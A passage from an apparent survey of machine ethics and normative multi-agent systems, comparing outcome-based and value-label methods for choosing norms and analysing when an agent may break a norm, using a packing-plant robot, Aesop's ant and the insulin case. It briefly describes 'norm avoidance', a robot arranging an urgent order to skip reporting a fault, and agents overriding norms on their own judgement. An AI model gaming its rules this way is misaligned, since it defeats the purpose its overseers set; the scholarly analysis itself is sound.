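The second premise is hard to dispute, since regimentation puts some states out of reach and a sanction changes where an action leads. But the premises show only that outcomes count for or against a norm, not that nothing else does. Montes and colleagues come closest to arguing that only outcomes count, using the example of a shopper. If asked why she paid for her groceries, she would probably say that it was the right thing to do, and hardly anyone would say that theft might spread until society fell into anarchy. Montes and colleagues treat preventing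 that anarchy as the real function of the value, and the shopper's answer as a convenient shortcut. That may explain why people came to value honesty, but it doesn't follow that honesty matters only for that reason. A shopper who knew that nobody would ever find out or copy her if she stole could still think she owed the shop its money.

### The case for and against labels

The main alternative to judging norms by their outcomes is to label acts or norms with values, so that "reporting a fault" counts as good for security whatever it leads to. Montes and colleagues raise two objections. First, labelled examples leave the goal behind them implicit, and perhaps unknown even to the designer, so people may lose control of the agent. Second, acts are hard to label because one act can serve some values and damage others, to different degrees.

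The objection about degrees is weak, because a label can be a number for each value, but the objection about hidden goals is more serious. Suppose the pallet robot finds a loose guard on a machine that the plant has already scrapped. Reporting it is still labelled good for security, although nobody will use the machine again. An agent with the goal of keeping injuries low could work out that the report is pointless.

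Defenders of labels can reply that people judge acts far more reliably than they predict what will happen to a society. Almost anyone can see what is wrong with reading a colleague's private messages to find out about faults, even though few could estimate how many injuries it would prevent. The available forecasts are also unreliable. One simulated society predicted more cooperation where cooperation among people had fallen. And some judgements about acts don't seem to be forecasts. People who learned that reading the messages had prevented two injuries might still object to it without being mistaken about the facts.

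### Choosing norms from a table of support

A research group around Marc Serramia and Maite Lopez-Sanchez has developed the label approach furthest. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) starts from Madrid's website for citizens' proposals, where somebody had to choose a set that fitted together from more than two thousand proposals. Two norms can be incompatible or interchangeable, or one can be a more general version of the other. A "sound" set contains no conflicts and no redundancy.

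*Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) adds moral values to the choice of norms. Its value support function is a table, filled in beforehand, that rates each norm's support for each value from −1 to +1. The decision maker ranks the values, and higher-ranked values get larger weights. A norm's score is the sum of its support for each value times that value's weight, and a set's score is the sum of its norms' scores. Standard optimisation software then searches for the sound set with the highest score, and can also take the norms' costs into account. With 5,000 candidate norms, the search typically took under four minutes.

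The paper's example is an airport border where free movement ranks above safety. One norm lets everyone cross freely, and others require passengers to register a passport or fill in a form. The paper's answer is to let everyone cross freely and make either locals or visitors fill in the form. These two norms clash, and the paper's own formula does not support combining them. With weights of 2 for free movement and 1 for safety, free crossing scores 2 − 1 = 1 and the form for locals scores 1 − 2 = −1, so free crossing does better alone. The paper's answer follows only if the negative scores are ignored. The software also couldn't detect the clash, because nobody had listed the two norms as incompatible.

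Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, list the missing conflicts and drop the numbers, so the decision maker states only which values each norm promotes and how the values rank. Serramia et al. object that under the earlier method, many norms serving a lesser value can together outscore one norm serving a greater value. In a larger version of the airport example, free crossing scores 2, but a passport check, a security check and a customs form score 1 each, so these three are chosen with a total of 3. This comparison again leaves out negative scores. With them, free crossing would be chosen by 1 to −3. The new method first compares how many of the most preferred norms each set contains, and considers less preferred norms only to break a tie. It chooses free crossing if free movement ranks first, and the three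 safety norms if safety ranks first or the two values tie.

A strict ranking also has a drawback, since no number of safety norms can outweigh one norm that slightly helps free movement. The 2020 method assumes that all candidate norms are beneficial, so adding a compatible norm always improves a set. In the packing plant, a reporting duty that everyone ignored would count as an improvement.

### Deriving support from judgements of acts

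The table of support has to come from somewhere. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023) derives it from two judgements about each action: how praiseworthy it is to do it, d, and how praiseworthy it is to omit it, o. Both run from −1 to +1, and they can't both be positive or both negative. An obligation to do the action then supports the value to degree

(d − o) / 2.

A prohibition gets the obligation's number with the opposite sign. A permission gets a fraction of the obligation's number, and the decision maker chooses the fraction.

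Using two judgements lets the method recognise good acts that go beyond duty. In the paper's example, agents walk along a path with litter on it. Cleaning up the litter in one's way scores 0.8 for civility, but leaving it scores 0 because it belongs to somebody else. A duty to clean it up therefore gets only 0.4. Civility counts twice as much as timeliness:

| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total |
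|---|---|---|---|
| must clean up litter in one's way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| must clean up all litter one sees | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| may kick litter out of one's way | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A second example uses answers from the European Values Study, a large survey, to decide whether a country should permit justified divorce and adoption by same-sex couples. The method recommends permitting both in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania, where religious and non-religious respondents alike disapproved on average. The paper offers this only as an illustration, but it shows that the method relies on what respondents think of these acts. The calculation ignores what happens to children whom nobody adopts or to people who can't leave a violent marriage, which an agent that held the outcome view would at least have to find out.

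The paper describes its approach as "inherently utilitarian" and lists this as a limitation. The approach is utilitarian in that it adds up scores and picks the largest total. But people assign the scores to acts, so the method itself doesn't forecast outcomes, though those people may have done so when choosing the scores.

### A case where the two approaches disagree

Suppose the packing plant can adopt only one of two norms. The first is a duty for any worker who notices a fault to report it to the supervisor in person. The second is a permission for the worker to leave an anonymous note. Management cares only about security. It assigns 0.9 to reporting in person and −0.9 to failing to do so, because a named witness can show the mechanic where to look. It assigns 0.6 to leaving a note and 0 to not leaving one. The duty scores (0.9 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.9, while the permission can score at most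 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. The judgement method therefore selects the duty.

An agent that held the outcome view would compare the two norms by how many of the plant's 120 faults a year would stay unrepaired. Suppose that mechanics repair every reported fault and that, because of the shunning, workers would report 30% of faults if they had to do it in person but 60% if they could leave a note. Then 84 faults would stay unrepaired under the duty and 48 under the permission. If the value function is 1 − u/60, where u is the number of unrepaired faults, the duty scores −0.4 and the permission scores 0.2, so the agent selects the permission.

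Management may well be right that reporting in person is the better act, but the norm's effect depends on how many workers do it, which a score for a single act doesn't include. The outcome view handles this case better, provided that its forecast is roughly right. If workers would in fact report more than 60% of faults in person, the agent would have chosen the wrong norm.

### Behaviours as well as end states

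Schwartz's definition of values fits the first premise badly, because it covers desirable behaviours as well as end states. Someone who values honesty may want people to tell the truth and also want the trust that results. A norm requiring truthfulness might then be good by that value even if it leaves the group no better off.

Montes and colleagues allow a norm to be judged by more than the final state it produces. They count the sequence of actions that led to that state as part of the outcome, and they deny holding an "ends justify any means" position. They also allow an agent to consider how suitable an action is in itself, as duty-based ethics does. The tax model, however, scores only the final state.

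This saves the premise but makes the view much less distinctive. If an outcome includes everything that anyone did, a designer can write almost any moral theory as a value function. For example, the designer could give −1 to every history that contains a lie, and the agent would then reject norms for a reason unrelated to the state the group ends up in. Philosophers call this consequentialising. A defender of duty-based ethics could accept much of the resulting theory and object only to calling it consequentialist.

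### Punishing an innocent person

A harder test of the step from the premises to the conclusion is a case where a rule improves outcomes by punishing the innocent. Suppose the plant's management adopts a secret rule that whenever a loose guard injures someone and nobody admits to having left it loose, the supervisor accuses an innocent worker and fines him 500 euros. The others believe the accusation and take more care, so injuries fall from 1.62 a year to 1, while one innocent worker a year pays the fine. The rule is an improvement by the standard of security, but most people would call it wrong, even if injuries fell further.

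One reply is that the forecast is naive. In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), the philosopher John Rawls called such a practice "telishment" and asked who would have the power to choose the victims, what would stop officials from abusing that power, and how people would feel once they knew that any sentence might be a fraud. The practice as a whole looks far worse than a single successful deception, so judging norms instead of acts helps here. But the reply depends on officials being corruptible and secrets leaking. An automated enforcer that chose its victims by a fixed procedure and never leaked would remove much of the danger, but few people would think better of the rule.

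The agent could instead score the plant's whole path through the year, counting each injury as a loss of 1 and each punishment of an innocent person as a loss of w. The secret rule prevents 0.62 injuries and punishes one innocent worker, so the agent rejects it if w is above 0.62. Scoring the path means accepting that final states are not all that matters. But preventing enough injuries can still outweigh punishing an innocent person. If the rule prevented five injuries a year, the agent would reject it only if w were above 5. The agent would also still approve of framing one worker if this stopped a mob from punishing two equally innocent others. The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called this way of thinking a "utilitarianism of rights".

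Nozick thought that rights limit what anyone may do, even to prevent more violations of the same right. An agent can follow this idea by discarding every norm that permits punishing a person known to be innocent, then choosing the remaining norm with the best outcomes. This step is simple to add to the software that Serramia and colleagues use, which gives each norm a variable that is 1 if the chosen set includes the norm and 0 if not. A designer can fix the variable of each discarded norm at 0.

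Treating rights as constraints departs furthest from judging norms by outcomes alone, because a norm that violates one is then bad whatever its outcomes. The constraints also need careful wording. Any realistic system of fines punishes some innocent people by mistake, so a ban on all risk of this would rule out every fine. A ban on punishing people whom the enforcer knows to be innocent avoids this problem, but it gives the enforcer a reason not to check whether they are.

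### How many people to imagine following the rule

Rule consequentialism is the moral theory closest to the outcome view. It judges acts by whether they follow rules, and it judges the rules by their outcomes. Its defenders disagree about how many people to imagine following a rule when judging its outcomes.

Consider two possible rules for the plant, where two people a year now get hurt by machines with open guards. Under the tag rule, anyone who opens a guard must hang a red tag on the machine, and workers may start an untagged machine without looking. If a share c of the workers follow it, suppose that injuries are

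2(1 − c) + 4c(1 − c).

The first term is the old risk, which remains to the extent that workers ignore the rule. The second is the new risk that a worker who trusts the tags will start a machine that a colleague has left open and untagged. Under the check rule, every worker looks at the guard before starting a machine, and injuries are 2 − 1.5c.

| Share of workers who follow the rule | Injuries with the tag rule | Injuries with the check rule |
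|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 1.04 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.25 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 1.63 |
| average over all levels from 0 to 100% | 1.67 | 1.25 |

The simplest version of the theory assumes that everyone follows the rule, and so favours tags. This leads to bad advice when some people don't. A rule against ever using force, for instance, would do no harm if everyone followed it, but could be disastrous for people who faced an attacker.

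Brad Hooker, in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), therefore imagines that the overwhelming majority of each new generation has internalised the rules, and he suggests 90% as a working figure. He also takes into account the effort of teaching them. If we ignore that effort and assume that everyone who has internalised a rule follows it, tags still produce the better outcome at 90% but the worse one at 80%. The result therefore depends on which figure we choose, and it is difficult to justify one over the other.

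Michael Ridge, in *Introducing Variable-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* (2006), averages a rule's results over every level of acceptance instead of picking one level. This favours the check rule, but it gives 3% acceptance as much weight as 60%, even if 3% will never happen. Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), considers a demanding test, which a rule passes only if things would go better with any number of people following it than with nobody following it. The tag rule would fail because it causes more injuries than having no rule when fewer than half the workers follow it.

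An agent choosing a rule for an actual plant can do better by forecasting the probability of each level of compliance and using those probabilities to average the injuries, rather than the compliance levels. Suppose there is a 70% chance that everyone follows the rule and a 30% chance that only half do. The tag rule then leads to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 expected injuries and the check rule to 0.725, so the tag rule is better. But average compliance is 85%, and at that level the tag rule would cause 0.81 injuries and the check rule 0.725, so an agent that used the average level would wrongly choose the check rule.

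Scoring rules by forecast lets people's bad behaviour count against good rules, a problem that Hooker's approach partly avoids. The plant's duty to report scores poorly because workers shun anyone who obeys it. Management has good reason not to rely on the duty this year, but the shunning gives it little reason to think that reporting is the wrong thing to require. An agent could report both the forecast score and the score at full compliance. A large gap between them would suggest that management should try to reduce the shunning before it gives up on the rule.

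### Whether rules collapse into single acts

Critics have long argued that judging rules by their outcomes amounts to judging each act by its outcome. David Lyons worked out a careful version of the argument in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965). If breaking a rule in some case does more good than following it, the rule would have better outcomes with an exception for that case. A rule with every such exception would require whatever act has the best outcome each time.

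Adding exceptions to a rule works only if people apply them correctly. Suppose that for six of the plant's 120 faults a year, stopping the machine for repairs is riskier than leaving the fault alone, and that not reporting these six would prevent 0.12 injuries. Management could let workers keep quiet whenever they judge that a report would do more harm than good. But if workers then also failed to report 30 ordinary faults, each with a 1 in 50 chance of injuring someone, this would cause 0.6 injuries. Requiring workers to report every fault is therefore better, even though six of those reports a year do more harm than good.

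The defence is weaker for artificial agents. If a robot never misjudged a fault, the exception would improve outcomes and the rule would collapse. If each of the six correct silences prevents as much harm as a wrong one causes, the exception does more good than harm as long as the robot makes fewer than six mistakes a year. So the collapse is a matter of degree, and the best rules for accurate agents will contain more exceptions than the best rules for people. Even a perfect robot's exceptions must be limited, because its colleagues have to be able to predict what it will do.

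Hooker instead argues that rule consequentialism matches our considered moral convictions, and ties them together, better than its rivals do. He doesn't rest his case on the claim that only good outcomes matter. This defense protects him from the charge that he worships rules at the expense of their purpose, but it isn't available to anyone who holds that only outcomes make a norm good.

### Thick models of value

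*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) takes a position that fits neither side. It criticises two common ways of representing values. One is a preference ordering or utility function, which records that someone prefers A to B but not why, so the same ranking could come from a value, an addiction or social pressure. The other is plain text, such as a list of principles for a language model, which leaves open what a value is and how values relate to each other.

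"Thick models of value" are a proposed family of representations with more structure than a preference ordering. Such a model should separate lasting values from passing tastes, represent values and norms that people share, and include the reasons behind a value so that an agent can apply it in new situations. It might record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. When two groups disagree about free speech, a preference ordering shows only that they rank it differently, whereas a thick model would contain reasons that they could debate.

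By this standard, the value functions in the outcome view are thin. If a manager defines security as few entries in the fault log, nothing in the formula shows that this is a mistake. A thick model would record that security matters because machines can maim people, and an agent could then see that an empty log does not serve that purpose. Edelman and colleagues describe a similar process in social media, where a user's wish for meaningful connection is reduced to engagement metrics, then to daily active users, then to quarterly revenue.

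A thick model might also help with the case of the framed worker. If it recorded that punishment is supposed to respond to a wrong the person has done, an agent could object to the secret rule without needing a weight w or a list of forbidden norms. The first premise of the outcome argument would then be false, because values would consist partly of reasons, which no list of desirable states can capture.

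But somebody has to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues compare their constraints to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences without determining what they say. The comparison makes this decision look more neutral than it is. Workers in the plant might call their silence loyalty, which sounds like a value, while management would call it peer pressure, which the model is supposed to filter out. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Even with a perfect account of why security matters, an agent would still need to forecast how many workers will report a fault in person to choose between the duty and the anonymous notes.

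## When an agent should comply with a norm and when it should break it

A bad norm can still be worth obeying while others follow it. Suppose the packing plant's one-way system sends trucks the long way round to the loading bay. Everyone would save time if the plant reversed it, but a robot that took the shorter route alone would meet the other trucks head-on. Following a good norm can also be wrong in a particular case. *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2016) gives the example of a park where bollards keep vehicles out. This protects visitors, but if one of them has a heart attack, the ambulance can't get in.

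To judge a norm, an agent compares the outcomes with and without it. To judge a single act, the agent takes the norm and other people's expectations as given, then compares the outcomes of complying with the norm and breaking it. Regimentation, like the bollards, makes breaking the norm impossible, so Bench-Capon and Modgil reject it for agents that will face situations nobody foresaw. They also object that sanctions discourage an agent from breaking a norm even when it should. An enforcer can waive the penalty, but only if it agrees that the violation was right, and enforcers rarely agreed with dissidents such as Gandhi and Mandela.

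An agent can use a threshold of willingness to comply to decide when to break a norm, but the threshold doesn't give it a reason it could defend. Value-based practical reasoning is meant to provide one. The agent constructs arguments for and against each action from the values at stake, and a ranking of those values determines which arguments it accepts.

### From moves to arguments

Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, start with a map of the situation, which they call an action-based alternating transition system. It lists the possible states, the agents, and the actions open to each agent in each state. What happens next depends on the joint action, meaning what all the agents do at once, so no agent controls the result alone. Every move then gets a label for every value:

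δ(q, q′, v) = +, − or =

The label shows whether moving from state q to state q′ promotes value v, demotes it or leaves it unchanged. Unlike a value function, it gives only the direction of the change, so it doesn't distinguish a small loss from a large one.

The agent uses the labels to build arguments of a fixed form:

1. The circumstances are R.
2. Action A would change them to S.
3. S would achieve goal G.
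4. Achieving G would promote value V.
5. So the agent should do A.

A negative version recommends an action because the action avoids a state that would demote a value. A positive argument for the pallet robot might be that a guard is loose, reporting it would get it repaired, and the repair would promote security by keeping hands out of the belt.

Such an argument stands only until someone raises a good objection. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list 17 critical questions that can produce one:

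- Four ask whether the steps hold: whether the circumstances are as described, the action has the stated consequences, those consequences achieve the goal, and the goal serves the value.
- Three ask whether there is another way to reach the same consequences, goal or value.
- Four concern side effects, such as harm to another value or the loss of a chance to promote one.
- Four ask whether the circumstances, action, consequences and goal are possible at all.
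- One asks whether the value is legitimate.
- One asks whether the other agents are guaranteed to do their part.

The robot's argument for reporting would fail the last question if the only mechanic had gone home.

Each objection is an argument that attacks the first one, and it often serves its own value. The attack succeeds unless the argument under attack serves a higher-ranked value. For example, the objection that a report would delay an order fails if the report serves security and the agent ranks security above punctuality. An objection about facts can't fail this way, because Atkinson and Bench-Capon rank truth above every other value. The agent then looks for a largest possible set of arguments that don't defeat each other and that together defeat every outside argument that defeats one of them. If two values rank equally, there may be two such sets, and the agent can act on either.

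### The ant and the grasshopper

In Aesop's fable, an ant spends the summer storing food while a grasshopper sings. In winter the grasshopper asks the ant for food, the ant refuses, and the grasshopper starves. Bench-Capon and Modgil map the story as a set of states, each recording who is alive, who has food, and whether it is summer or winter. The ant's choice comes in winter, when both are alive and only the ant has food. They use the same map for the parable of the Prodigal Son, in which a father takes back a son who has wasted his inheritance.

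In *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms*, Bench-Capon finds two norms in the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. The first is that one must work in the summer, and the second is that those who don't work should starve. The ant breaks the second norm if he gives the grasshopper food.

Suppose first that the only values are life and pleasure. One argument is that the ant should give the grasshopper food so that she lives. The other is that he should refuse so that he can feast on his store. Each argument attacks the other. If he ranks her life above his pleasure, only the attack on the argument for refusing succeeds, so he gives. If he ranks his pleasure higher, he refuses, but Bench-Capon and Modgil cite earlier work in which it is immoral to put one's own lesser value above a more important value of someone else's.

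The norm of working in summer gives the ant a better reason to refuse. Because the grasshopper broke it, his refusal can serve justice as a punishment. The father in the parable instead ranks mercy above justice. The ant's decision therefore depends on his ranking and on what he believes about the grasshopper:

| The ant's ranking or belief | What he does | The norm that idlers should starve |
|---|---|---|
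| his pleasure ranks above her life | refuses | he keeps it for a selfish reason |
| her life ranks above his pleasure, and justice plays no part | gives | he breaks it |
| justice ranks above her life | refuses | he keeps it |
| mercy ranks above justice, and he expects her to work next summer | gives | he breaks it |
| mercy ranks above justice only for a first offence, and this is her second | refuses | he keeps it |
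| her singing was a service, and he owes her for it | gives | it arguably doesn't apply |

In the last row, the role of justice is reversed, and it now requires the ant to pay. He can tell a first offence from a second only if the states in his map include past events.

The grasshopper's choice in summer shows how assumptions about others can lead an agent to break a norm. Playing gives her pleasure now and kills her only if the ant refuses her food in winter. Suppose she ranks her life above her pleasure. If she expects the ant to punish her, the argument for playing fails and she works. If she expects mercy, the same ranking lets her break the norm, because her life is not at risk and the argument for playing holds. But that ranking considers only her own interests, and someone who also counted the ant's labour might reject her justification.

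The example also shows a weakness in the method. Only a guarantee satisfies the last critical question, so a 1% chance that the ant will refuse supports the objection as much as a 90% chance does. The grasshopper needs another way to decide which risks to take seriously.

Sometimes the method permits either complying with a norm or breaking it. Suppose the ant has promised to pay the grasshopper for singing, but the harvest fails and there is food for only one of them. Bench-Capon and Modgil think the ant could justify keeping his promise and starving, or breaking it and surviving. They support the second choice by quoting Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person in urgent need may lawfully take what belongs to someone else.

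### Acting without all the facts

An agent with an acceptable ranking may still not know enough to apply it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and will soon die without it. Carla, who is also diabetic, has some at home. Hal has to decide whether to break in and take it, and whether to compensate her. Each of them has two values at stake: life, and freedom, which here means still having money. If Hal ranks life above freedom and treats the two people equally, the arguments give these answers:

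| | Carla has money | Carla has no money |
|---|---|---|
| Hal has money | take it; compensation is optional | take it and compensate her |
| Hal has no money | take it | leave it |

Hal knows whether he has money, but not whether Carla does. If he has money, he can take the insulin and compensate her, which is acceptable whether or not she has money. If he has none, neither choice is right in both cases. Taking the insulin might kill Carla, and leaving it might mean dying to save her the price of a replacement. Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that taking it in this case is not morally correct but is morally excusable, because it would be too demanding to expect Hal to put Carla's money above his life.

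### Combining values and giving reasons

The ant and Hal each reason from a single ranking. Elessar, a framework that Ajmeri and co-authors presented in 2020, instead combines several users' value preferences to choose an ethically appropriate action. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh compare earlier work in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024) and point out that Elessar doesn't give other agents reasons.

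Agents in the Exanna framework give reasons for their actions. In one example, Bella goes to the office without a mask because there is no infection risk there and because masks give her eczema. Her colleague Alice cares about health, so Bella gives her only the first reason and keeps her eczema private. An Exanna agent sends an observer the rule behind its action, but leaves out private facts unless they relate to a value that it or the observer holds. The observer updates its beliefs, works out what it would have done itself, and accepts the reason if that matches what the first agent did.

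Tzeng and colleagues tested this by simulating a pandemic in three societies. In each society, 200 agents moved between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital, and decided whether to wear masks. Half the agents valued only health and half valued only freedom. The agents shared everything they knew in one society, their full decision rules in another, and only the selected reasons in the third. Each society ran ten times, for 30,000 steps per run.

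| Average result | Share everything | Share full rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| reasons that observers accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| payoff, on a scale from −3 to 3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| private information kept back | 0% | almost 0% | 25% |
| departure from the agent's own goal, from 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Acceptance rose by only two percentage points, which Tzeng and colleagues describe as a large effect because results varied little between runs. Agents in all three societies gave reasons, so the experiment can't show that explaining a violation works better than staying silent. Exanna agents received more penalties at first and then learned to depart from their own goals, so some of their higher payoff may come from giving way to others rather than from the reasons. The agents also knew each other's values, which strangers usually don't.

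### Arguing about exceptions

*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* covers reasons that an agent gives after acting. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* uses arguments to determine, before the agent acts, whether a norm applies. Each stakeholder, such as the user, the manufacturer or the police, has an avatar, which is a stored model of that stakeholder's reasoning. Suppose a norm forbids a robot taxi to speed. One avatar supplies the argument that the passenger urgently needs a hospital, which defeats the norm. Another supplies the argument that the road is icy, which defeats the exception, so the norm applies again. In general, an argument is accepted if no argument attacks it, or if other accepted arguments defeat all those that attack it.

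When a standing exception defeats a norm, the taxi doesn't violate that norm by acting against it. This matters because the pipeline builds on an earlier design by Neufeld, in which an agent learns by trial and error to estimate each action's expected reward and expected number of violations. The agent discards actions whose expected violations exceed a limit, then chooses the one with the highest expected reward from the rest. If every action exceeds the limit, it keeps only those with the fewest expected violations.

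Suppose driving slowly has an expected reward of 3 and no violations, while speeding has an expected reward of 9 and one violation. If the limit is zero violations, the taxi drives slowly, and it would do so even if speeding had a reward of 900. If the hospital exception is accepted, speeding no longer counts as a violation, so the taxi speeds. Hal weighs his values each time he acts, whereas the taxi follows any norm that the stakeholders' arguments don't defeat, as long as it has an action that stays within the limit.

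The thesis tests two versions of this design on a simulated taxi, to see whether the taxi can learn its job while following the relevant norms. A separate component extracts exceptions from data about behaviour, so designers don't have to write them all by hand. The thesis compares this component's predictions with those of a standard classifier.

### Why others may not want an agent to use its judgement

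People rely on norms to predict what others will do. An agent that breaks norms on its own judgement is harder to rely on, even if its judgement is good. In the insulin simulations, a third agent, the State, can supply insulin. When Carla expects it to do so, she never buys her own, even if she can afford to. But Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that she would be foolish to rely on officials who decided case by case whether to supply insulin. The policy of supplying it could then fail even if the officials decided each case well.

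Publishing an agent's ranking only partly helps others predict its choice, because the choice also depends on what the agent believes. A truck driver who knew that the pallet robot ranked safety first would still have to guess what it had detected around the next corner. Atkinson and Bench-Capon think it is safest to assume that strangers are selfish, but they add that much of ordinary life depends on people being able to expect better of each other.

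The agent may also be wrong about whether a violation is justified. Suppose that, compared with complying, a justified violation does 10 units of good and a mistaken one does 40 units of harm. An agent that is 90% sure expects a gain of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, so it breaks the norm. If it is right only 75% of the time when it is that sure, each violation actually does 0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 10 = 2.5 units of harm on average. A hundred robots with the same software might all make the same mistake.

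The ranking itself can cause errors. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest deriving it from court decisions and from stories a society uses to teach morals. They avoid machine learning here because it is good at finding common rules but not the exceptional cases in which an agent should break them. They also think fables and parables leave little doubt about which value should come first. Yet their own two stories support opposite answers to the same choice, so a designer would have to decide whether the robot should follow the ant's example or the father's.

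### Ways to limit the damage

An agent that breaks a norm can explain why. Tzeng and colleagues tested this, but only with simulated observers and without a comparison group of agents that gave no explanation. An explanation can help people predict what the agent will do next time, but it comes too late for a driver who has just met the robot head-on. And if the agent leaves out some of the facts behind its decision to protect privacy, a supervisor can't fully check its judgement.

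Asking a person before breaking a norm protects against overconfidence. In the example with 10 units of good and 40 of harm, suppose the agent asks someone who always judges correctly and stops every mistaken violation. If the agent is right 75% of the time, asking gains an average of 7.5 units minus any harm from the delay, while acting alone loses 2.5. Asking is then better than always complying if the delay does less than 7.5 units of harm. But there may be no time to ask, which is why the taxi's stakeholders have avatars. The person may also have a bad motive, like a manager who wants an empty fault log. The mask and insulin simulations don't include a person whom an agent can consult.

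A designer could instead allow violations only in listed cases, which others can read in advance. Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider four possible laws for Hal and find that no law treats him and Carla equally and also leads to a good outcome in every situation. One law would let Hal take the insulin but require him to compensate Carla if he can. It always leads to a good outcome, but favours Carla when both have money. They suggest a legislature might accept this bias to stop a selfish Hal from leaving her without insulin or money.

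A list of exceptions also gives an agent something to exploit. If the pallet robot may skip a report while it carries an urgent order, it might learn to pick up an urgent order before it passes a loose guard. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* calls this norm avoidance and doubts that careful drafting can prevent it, since programmers have often missed basic flaws. The thesis tests several remedies in small simulated problems, which differ in whether the agent or something else triggers the exception and in whether the agent could reach its goal without breaking any norm. Such tests can show whether an agent abuses its exceptions, but not whether the list covers the emergencies the agent will meet.

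Finally, the agent can count the damage a violation does to the norm. Suppose the robot finds one of the plant's few faults that are safer left alone, and reporting it would cause 0.05 more expected injuries than keeping quiet. The robot should keep quiet if its silence doesn't influence anyone else. But if workers notice and leave three ordinary faults unreported, they add 3 / 50 = 0.06 expected injuries, so the robot should report the fault. If it explained its silence and only one worker copied it, the added harm would be 0.02, and keeping quiet would be better.

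Bench-Capon gives some support for counting this damage, citing simulations in which norms collapse unless agents punish violations. But the simulations don't test whether an agent can estimate how many people will copy it. That estimate matters for bad norms too, because weakening a bad norm is a benefit. If the robot openly reported a loose guard, it might encourage workers who are waiting for someone else to break the plant's norm of silence. Or they might decide that the robot's example doesn't count, because nobody can punish a robot by shunning it.

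## Agreeing on norms when agents hold different values

A norm binds everyone in a group, but each member judges it by their own values. In the packing plant, a duty to report faults in person might score 0.6 with a worker who cares most about security and −0.5 with one who cares most about getting on with her colleagues. People can also mean different things by the same word. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of fairness, which can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. Two agents could therefore agree to judge a norm by its fairness and still score it in opposite ways.

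*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and concluded that value alignment partly consists of balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. Agents that need to share a norm have to find out what the others value, evaluate a proposed norm from their perspective, and agree on one norm for everyone.

### Learning what others value

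Two recent methods infer values from choices. Both describe a person's values with a grounding, which scores each option on each value, and a set of weights, which measure how much each value matters to that person.

The weights an agent gives its values contain more information than a ranking of those values. In an example from the 2026 paper on learning agents' value systems, a short route through a congested city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4. She takes the motorway, although it is slower and she cares more about efficiency. An observer who assumed that people always act on their most important value would wrongly conclude that she cares more about sustainability.

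*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that first learns the grounding from comparisons, in which experts state how much better one course of action serves a value than another. It then adjusts the weights until an agent with those weights would behave like the agent being observed. The method was tested on simulated firefighters, who balance professional caution against saving lives at any risk, and on simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network. When the learned values were used to predict which of two random courses of action an agent would prefer, they were wrong less than 1% of the time for the firefighters and at most about 5% of the time for the drivers.

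The estimated weights were sometimes wrong. One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Driving on fast roads in this network also uses less fuel, so both sets of weights lead to nearly the same routes. The error would matter for a new norm that saves fuel but lengthens trips, such as a low speed limit. The method would overestimate this driver's support for the limit, because it would give weight to the saved fuel and too little weight to the lost time.

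These simulated agents chose exactly as the model assumes, by adding up weighted values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* used real people, 388 train travellers in Switzerland who each made nine choices between two routes. A single set of weights matched 80.7% of their choices, where guessing would match half. Sorting the travellers into three groups with different weights raised this to 84.5%:

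| Group | Travellers (average over ten runs) | Largest weights | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| comfort | 262 | comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| speed | 88 | time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| price | 38 | cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

Business trips made up 23% of the speed group and 9% of the whole sample, although the method never used the purpose of a trip. This suggests that the groups reflect real differences between travellers. The weight on comfort is less certain. The researchers defined a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. This left 28% of the comparisons undecided, and the method could settle them in whichever way best fitted the travellers' choices. The researchers also wrote the definitions themselves instead of asking the travellers. Both papers assume that everyone in a group means roughly the same thing by each value, so neither test shows whether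 an agent can detect that two people define comfort differently.

A norm that already influences behaviour, like the plant's silence, also makes these weights hard to infer. Suppose reporting a fault gains a worker 1 on security, while a month of shunning costs her 3 on comfort. If she puts weight w on security and the rest on comfort, she reports when

w > 3(1 − w),

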